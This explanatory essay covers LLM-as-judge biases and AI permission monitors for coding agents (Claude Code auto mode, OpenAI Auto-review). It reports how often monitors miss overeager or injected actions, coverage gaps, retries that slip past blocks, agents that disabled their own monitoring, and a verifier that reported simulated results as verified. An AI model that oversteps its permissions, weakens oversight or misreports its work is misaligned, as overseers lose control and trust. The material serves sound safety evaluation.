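A developer could correct for length with a formula, but longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries for which human scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.79). Correcting for length there made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The same correction helped on another dataset, where human raters did not favour longer answers. A developer needs some human verdicts to know whether the correction is likely to help.

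### The judge's own answers and those of its relatives

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers win rates 10% and 25% higher, respectively, than human raters did, but they had too little data to rule out other explanations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated further in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each to say which of two news article summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written.

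If two judges applied the same standard, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's would add up to 1, but the totals were higher. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew in proportion to how well they recognised it. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers say the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

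Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still show the bias. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5. In an earlier study, it had strongly favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones, so an average near zero may hide two opposite biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which covers ten recent models, reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's also biases the verdict. Removing the labels is an easy precaution, but it wouldn't remove the preference that Panickssery and colleagues measured, because their main tests had no labels.

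Preference for related models is harder to establish, because a family's answers might be better. One way to control for quality is to take the rate at which a judge picks its relative's answers and subtract the average rate at which unrelated judges pick the same answers. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this and found a difference of +3.8% for a Gemma judge, +2.6% for a Llama judge and −2.8% for a Qwen judge, which picked its smaller relative's answers less often than the unrelated judges did. However, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that also read images, found a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong family pattern when leading models graded answers on child safety.

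Family preference seems to exist in some groups of judges, but it is small and its direction varies. Overlapping errors are probably a better reason to avoid a related judge. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second Qwen model auditing the first raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions with a misleading appeal to authority. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four biases tested.

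### What the judge knows and what it is shown

A judge can also fail because it does not have the right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten math questions with answers from two weak models, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Having it reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced them to 3.

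*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. A judge built on GPT-4o scored only 57%, not much better than chance. Judges have improved a great deal since then, as the results of Hossain and colleagues suggest, but so have the models they grade, and developers most want help with answers that are difficult to grade.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to write something with a given property and then to judge whether the result had it. Models that were more consistent in this sense also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even though one might want consistency in a model that judges its own work. This is only a correlation across ten models, but a plausible explanation is that a model can be consistent by applying the same wrong rule when it writes and when it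 checks, in which case it won't detect the mistake.

A judge that sees only the answer cannot detect some errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the cautious, fluent reply found no error in any of three runs, but it flagged the reply once it could read the passages.

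Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, using claims that people had checked against source documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it didn't flag, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so access to the source made a much bigger difference than the choice among these three judges. On another dataset, the judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with all of it.

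A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with one right answer, as Zheng and colleagues had also found. On news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, giving the judge the article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain.

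Feedback from a poorly informed judge can make a model's answers worse. On a test of following instructions, a model's answers initially met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, they met only 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, they met 87%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints, which is the more realistic case, did nearly as much damage. Kumar and colleagues had written down 83 predictions beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set, so the measured effects deserve more confidence than the theory behind them. In the dental example, giving the reviewing model a sample of real records in which parents and children share a phone number might have helped more than switching to a better model.

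### Judges of a different design

A judge that works on a different principle might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. A decision model reads an answer and a rubric and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text or reasoning first. The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much.

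The mistakes were largely the same, though. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. On criteria with several grades, the judges agreed with each other more than with the people, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. The two designs are also more alike than their outputs suggest, since the Decider is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with further training. Still, the overlap limits what a company can gain by combining them. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a language model. It beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points,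 even when they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. More expensive language models repeated the same errors.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm to a ranking than random ones. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) describe an extreme case in which a judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. Suppose two newer models get right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers disagrees with the key, so the better model gets the lower score. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, the ranking of models stayed almost intact.

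A developer can correct for the combined effect of a judge's biases without identifying each one. People label a small random sample of answers, and the developer compares those labels with the judge's verdicts and adjusts the judge's overall score by the average difference. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either skip this and treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rules of thumb. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

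In their setting, every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), and a human label establishes which. The aim is to estimate the model's average score from n labelled answers and an unlimited supply of cheap verdicts from the judge:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled answers

The second term removes the bias, but it varies from sample to sample because it comes from only n answers, and extra verdicts can't reduce that variation. The variation is small only if the verdicts track the labels closely. Let r be the correlation between verdicts and labels (not the error correlation between two models). Dorner and colleagues show that even with the best weighting of the judge's verdicts, n labels are worth at most n / (1 − r²) labels used without the judge. If r² cannot exceed ½, this is at most 2n, which gives the limit of two.

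Their proof uses calculus, but counting the judge's rejections also shows why the result holds. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes. If it rejects 60 of the wrong answers, it accepts the other 40, so at least 60 of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. The same arithmetic works for any number of wrong answers it rejects, so at most half of its rejections are justified. For any judge that does better than chance, r² is no larger than the share of rejections that are justified multiplied by the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The first share is at most ½ and the second at most 1, so r² is at most ½.

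The table applies the formula to three hypothetical judges of this model, whose true score is 90%.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected (of 900) | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Agreement with labels | r² | What 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most errors | 40 | 30 | 89% | 0.09 | 550 |
| Catches every error but is too strict | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0.44 | 900 |
| More accurate than the model | 20 | 90 | 97% | 0.71 | 1,710 |

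The first judge agrees with people 89% of the time, but it would give the model a score of 93%, and correcting that score takes almost as many human labels as working without the judge. The second judge comes close to the theoretical limit. The theorem does not apply to the third judge because that judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades.

In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that using real judges less than doubled the value of labels in almost every case, and often raised it by much less. The exceptions occurred when leading models of the time graded a far weaker one.

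The theorem assumes that people label a random sample and that the correction must be unbiased for any model, without using knowledge of which questions are hard. Dorner and colleagues also tried sampling by topic, but this rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for the strongest models. The most debatable assumption is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Judging can be much easier, as Trębacz and colleagues argued for code review, and the limit is then higher. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, this method can multiply the value of the labels by up to 2/ε, which is four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes.

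### Letting the judge abstain

The theorem is about estimating an average from verdicts on every answer, but a judge could instead give a verdict only when it is likely to be right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops this idea, which is probably the best answer to the problems described so far. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes the cases where the first model's confidence is low. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a company can send the case to a person.

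Jung and colleagues set the threshold for "confident enough" with a calibration set, typically 500 comparisons that people had already judged. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it in small steps. At each step they count how often the verdicts above the threshold disagree with the human judgments, and calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the small sample. They stop lowering the threshold before that upper bound exceeds the error rate the user has chosen. This guarantees, with 90% probability in their experiments, that the verdicts the system does give will agree with people at least as often as the user asked.

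The guarantee holds with almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the system abstain too often. Models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them, so Jung and colleagues prompt the judge up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's past choices, and average the results. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4, this method roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement with people.

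With a target of 90% agreement with people on a set of summaries, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. At that rate, the model judges would decide about 5,570 of 10,000 summaries and leave about 4,430 for people. If the target were met, people would disagree with up to 557 of the models' verdicts. On conversations with chatbots, the system gave verdicts on 79% of cases with a target of 80%. GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case.

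The guarantee depends on the calibration cases resembling the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. That is encouraging for a company that switches from one ordinary chatbot to another. Training a chatbot on the judge's scores would be a harder test, because the training favours whatever answers the judge rates highly, including wrong ones.

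The guarantee also covers only agreement with a human majority, so it does not count errors that the people missed too. If a company uses the verdicts to compare models, abstention can also bias the comparison. Dorner and colleagues point out that this happens when the judge's abstention rate depends on how well the model being judged performs.

Confident shared errors are a more serious problem, because a case reaches a person only when the judge's confidence is low. A judge that shares the generator's mistaken assumption can be confident and wrong, and the simulated annotators don't protect against this because they are all the same model. Passing the case to another model may not help either, since Rao and Callison-Burch's language models often repeated the decision models' confident errors. The guarantee still holds on average, because the calibration labels count such errors when they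 occur, but the errors within a 10% allowance could all be of one kind. A judge in the dental pipeline could meet its target across thousands of scripts and still confidently approve every script that merges a parent's record with a child's.

A company that wants a much lower error rate needs many more labels. To guarantee 99.9% agreement with the same 90% assurance, it would need about 2,300 confident verdicts on labelled cases, with no disagreements. A shared error that occurs once in 5,000 cases would probably not appear in that sample.

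## Models that approve other models' actions

Someone can regrade an answer that a model judge overrated, but a monitor that decides whether an agent may act can approve an action that can't be undone. Coding agents used to pause for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a monitor that makes most of these decisions for the user.

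Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as an optional preview on March 24. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What reaches auto mode's classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of agent actions. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with specific commands the user has allowed in advance. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and reverse through version control. Actions in both tiers run unchecked. The third contains everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the folder. A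 separate Claude model, the classifier, allows or blocks each of these. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let almost any command skip the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, for example that the user had implicitly approved the step. It also removes the results of earlier commands because they might include text from a file or web page where an attacker has planted instructions (a prompt injection). A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

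If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, Anthropic's classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it, because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or results. But when Anthropic included this information, the classifier did worse on a test of dangerous actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

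The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the classifier reads the same material again, reasons about it and gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few reach the slower second stage.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

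### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It must request approval to do anything beyond those limits. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. The team behind OpenAI's code reviewer described the design in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

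The reviewing agent in OpenAI's Codex receives much of what Anthropic withholds. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews within one turn. The user can then approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

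Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. People therefore handled 3 requests instead of 720.

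The snapshot shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts anyone, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Suppose all seven denials were correct. If the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful requests, its score on a synthetic test, there were about 7.75 harmful requests and it approved fewer than one. If it caught only half, the same seven denials would mean it approved seven harmful requests.

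### How often the monitors miss

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" ones, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user allowed. The full system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones, or about nine. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, auto mode missed 5.7%.

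Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. Trębacz and colleagues do not give the number of cases. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager cases isn't evidence that it is better than auto mode, because OpenAI wrote or adapted its test cases, while Anthropic collected its 52 cases from actual work.

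Later figures vary widely with the test. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%), far more than paid testers blocked when shown the same commands. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

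Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of how often prompt injections succeed against different agents. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so nearly all of the difference came from the agents rather than their monitors. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitor seems to have prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

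Miss rates are much higher when the request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that left unclear how much the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Even among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

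### From a miss rate to a number of harmful actions

The number of harmful actions that get through depends on how many the agents attempt, which a company rarely knows. Suppose its agents send 100,000 actions to the classifier, which misses 17% of harmful ones and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocked actions that are harmful |
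|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

In the middle row, the monitor approves 17 harmful actions, about one in every 5,900 approvals. If the true miss rate were at either end of the plausible range, it would approve 9 or 30. An engineer who reviewed the blocked actions would find that five out of six were harmless, and might well conclude that the monitor was too strict.

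The calculation covers only actions that reach the classifier. If the agents also made 50 harmful edits inside the project folder, 67 of 150 harmful actions would be allowed, an overall miss rate of 45%.

Retries could let more dangerous actions through. An agent gets three attempts before a run of denials stops it. If it tried three different dangerous approaches and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that recognises one dangerous approach is likely to recognise a similar one, and the agent is instructed to look for something safer.

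### Recognising danger and knowing what the user allowed

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a command that overwrites shared code history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but had not mentioned overwriting history. In others, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

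This is partly a problem of accuracy. If the user has stated a limit and the classifier misreads it, a better model might read it correctly. But whether the agent may run a command depends on what someone with the right to permit it has decided, not on the command's effects. If nobody has decided, the classifier has no right answer to find, and if it approves the command, it makes a decision that belonged to somebody else.

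Models can follow permissions quite well when the permissions are on record. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each action the same and changed only the evidence about who had authorised it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once the employer withdraws it. Of eight checkers, two judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, designed to detect unsafe content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because the actions themselves did not look unsafe.

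Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when the permission is missing in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the tasks that Ji and colleagues had used to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded 143 actions that exceeded the intended limits. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of its earlier commands. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the monitor approved the action.

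The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions tested | Missed with the original request | Missed with the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10%, 3% |
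| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29%, 2% |

The Claude Code figures are rough, because the monitor judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The improvement is still far larger than that variation, and both kinds of error fell. When the agents themselves received the stated limits and repeated all the tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Using a stronger model as the monitor did much less. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 77 of the 84 Codex actions, and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82. For Claude Code, switching to Opus 5.5 reduced the misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to give second-stage verdicts and the software treated each refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another test, the number of blocks rose from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues had reported that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's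 intentions. That may be true in their cases but not here, because even a more capable model can't recover a limit that the user never wrote down.

Stated limits may also change how much information a monitor should receive. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure, adding the results of earlier commands did not help under the original requests (misses went from 58% to 62%). Once the limits were explicit, the same addition reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A monitor may need earlier results to identify a job's owner, but the owner matters only if the user has limited the agent to certain owners' jobs. Anthropic's decision to withhold results might therefore be right only for vague requests, although withholding them also protects against prompt injection.

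Anthropic's own instructions tell the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, it should have blocked many of these actions or sent them to the user, although it is reasonable to criticise the miss rates for blaming a monitor for not enforcing a rule it never received. Yang and colleagues recommend asking the user when the limits are unclear, but they did not measure how many interruptions this would cause. They also took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, which made them complete and correct, as real users' instructions often won't be.

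A monitor can also detect that an action lacks permission and still approve it. Codex's reviewer rates both the risk of an action and how well the user has authorised it. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small, none of which makes an action authorised.

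The user may not have the authority either. In the dental example, the engineer asked the agent to remove duplicates, so a monitor could reasonably find that the user had requested a deletion. But the session doesn't show whether the engineer was entitled to permit the irreversible deletion of the clinics' records, which is for the company and the clinics to decide. Both products allow for this to some extent. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. Administrators can add others, but someone in the company has to think of the rule first.

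### Stricter checks that discriminate no better

A monitor that blocks more actions will catch more harmful ones, but it may only be blocking more of everything. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this by changing how many planned actions a model reviewed at once. They took correct plans for shop assistants and other software agents, and made a copy of each with one wrong action at the end, such as cancelling another customer's order. The models judged the good and bad versions separately. These are the results for two of the six models on the shop tasks:

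| Actions reviewed at once | Llama 3.3 70B: bad plans rejected | Llama 3.3 70B: good plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

Han and colleagues score each model by taking the share of bad plans it rejects and subtracting the share of good plans it rejects. A model that rejects everything scores zero, the same as one that guesses. All six models scored highest when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. Missing information explains much of the drop in scores when they reviewed more. When a model reviews eight planned actions, none of them has run yet, so it can't read the results of the earlier ones. When the researchers supplied those results, Llama's score for eight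 actions rose from 0.035 to 0.490.

By the same subtraction, auto mode's first stage alone scores 0.849, since it catches 93.4% of overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage added, the figures are 83% and 0.4%, for a score of 0.826. By this measure, the second stage, which adds reasoning, makes the monitor more lenient but no better at telling the two kinds of action apart. But the measure weights both errors equally, and ordinary actions are far more common. In the middle row of the base-rate table, using the first stage alone would stop about 10 more harmful actions and block about 8,100 more harmless ones, which few companies would accept.

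Requiring a second model's approval can prevent wrong approvals but also block many legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B judge 1,215 access requests. It wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. When they also required approval from GPT-OSS Safeguard, no request was wrongly approved, but GPT-OSS Safeguard refused 171 legitimate requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

They also found that a monitor can appear strict because it is broken. In one set-up, a smaller Qwen model blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks occurred because the software couldn't read its reply. It let through only 10 of 80 legitimate actions. After the researchers fixed the reply format, the model still blocked every forbidden action and let through 71 legitimate ones, so a company that counted only blocked forbidden actions would have seen no difference.

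### Actions that never reach a monitor

A monitor can't block an action it never receives. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without checking. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. A developer can reverse an edit with version control, but may not be able to reverse what happens after another program reads the edited file. Auto-review has a similar gap because it doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox.

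Companies also monitor agents, often after they have acted, for signs that they are going against people's intentions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines how the company passes its internal agents' activity through several automated layers before people respond. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns outside developers that an action may be complete before the system flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action.

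Coverage is a problem here too. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has since said that it patched the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified the patches when Reuters published its article (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed in October that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

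### The companies' case for automatic approval

Both companies defend their monitors by pointing to what users do without them. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August. In June, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command to run without a request, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command that began with "python". A stricter system could therefore be less safe if people respond by turning it off.

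Trębacz and colleagues give another reason to use a separate agent for approval. An agent trained to finish a task has an incentive to treat approval as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Separating the two roles avoids this conflict and makes the approval decision easier to test and improve, but the two models can still make the same mistakes.

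Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Neither company presents its monitor as sufficient for everything. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks and arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. It advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. In its advice to developers on misalignment monitoring, OpenAI recommends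 human approval for consequential actions.

Anthropic's argument was easier to accept while auto mode was optional, because most people who chose it found the prompts a burden. Now that auto mode is the default, it also applies to people who used to read the prompts. They can still switch back, and they can follow the advice about high-stakes changes if they recognise such a change before it runs. The engineer at the dental company may not have recognised one, because they thought of the job as removing duplicates.

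## Teams of agents that verify one another's work

While a monitor judges one action at a time, a verifier in a team of agents usually judges a finished piece of work. Other agents build on that work once the verifier approves it, so a single false acceptance can spoil every later step.

### How an error passes through a team

In a common arrangement, a planner turns the request into instructions, an executor carries them out, and a verifier compares the result with the request and accepts it or sends it back.

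Suppose the dental company had used such a team. The planner might have turned "remove duplicate patients" into "merge records that share a surname and phone number". The executor could have written a script that followed this instruction perfectly, and a verifier that compared the script with the plan would have found nothing wrong. If another agent later sent appointment reminders from the merged records, nothing in its instructions would have prompted it to look for missing patients.

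In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions. In each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that led to the final failure. In the larger of their two collections, this mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. The most common kinds were bad decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the other agents worked on the wrong problem.

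In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, but they typically changed only their next action, and no response fully removed the mistaken belief.

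These figures describe only runs that failed. If an agent had noticed a contradiction and fixed the problem, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the 88% doesn't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general. A Claude model did all the annotation, and nobody has compared its labels with a full set of human ones. A partial check compared the step where the model marked the start of the error with the step people had marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs that had both labels.

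### When a verifier makes a long job more reliable

A verifier can also do harm, because it may reject correct work and the executor may then break it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula that includes both effects. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the job fails if any step does. Without a verifier, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. With one, each step succeeds with probability:

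p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- c is the catch rate, the probability that the verifier flags a wrong step (1 minus its false acceptance rate).
- r is the fix rate, the probability that the team repairs a wrong step once the verifier has flagged it.
- f is the false alarm rate, the probability that the verifier flags a correct step.
- b is the breakage rate, the probability that an attempt to fix a correct step damages it.

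The first term covers correct steps that remain correct after verification, and the second covers wrong steps that the verifier catches and the team repairs. If p = 0.95, f = b = 0.1, the verifier catches half of the errors, and the team fixes half of those, then p' is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.953. The table gives the chance of completing ten steps, for this executor and for a better one.

| Verifier | Ten steps at p = 0.95 | Ten steps at p = 0.99 |
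|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| Catches half of errors, half of those fixed, f = b = 0.1 | 62% | 84% |
| Catches a fifth of errors, half of those fixed, f = b = 0.1 | 57% | 83% |
| Catches a fifth of errors, three quarters of those fixed, no damage to correct work | 65% | 92% |

The same verifier can help a mediocre agent and hurt a good one, because a good agent makes fewer errors to fix and has more correct answers to spoil. A verifier helps only if the team fixes more errors than it introduces by acting on false alarms. Suppose false alarms lead the team to spoil 1% of correct answers. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the team has to fix more than 19% of the agent's errors to come out ahead. A team that fixes half of the errors flagged would then need a verifier that catches more than 38% of them. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the team has to fix more than 99% of its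 errors, which no realistic verifier could make possible.

The last row uses rates that Dastidar estimated for Leni, a business-analysis agent that Dastidar's company sells. After Leni edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the new values with the request. This check caught about a fifth of the wrong spreadsheets, and Leni repaired about three quarters of those. That rescued only 6 of 400 tasks, too few to estimate the fix rate precisely, but Dastidar saw no case in which a false alarm spoiled correct work. The rates are also for whole tasks, but the table applies them to single steps.

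### TeamBench: verifiers that approve failing work

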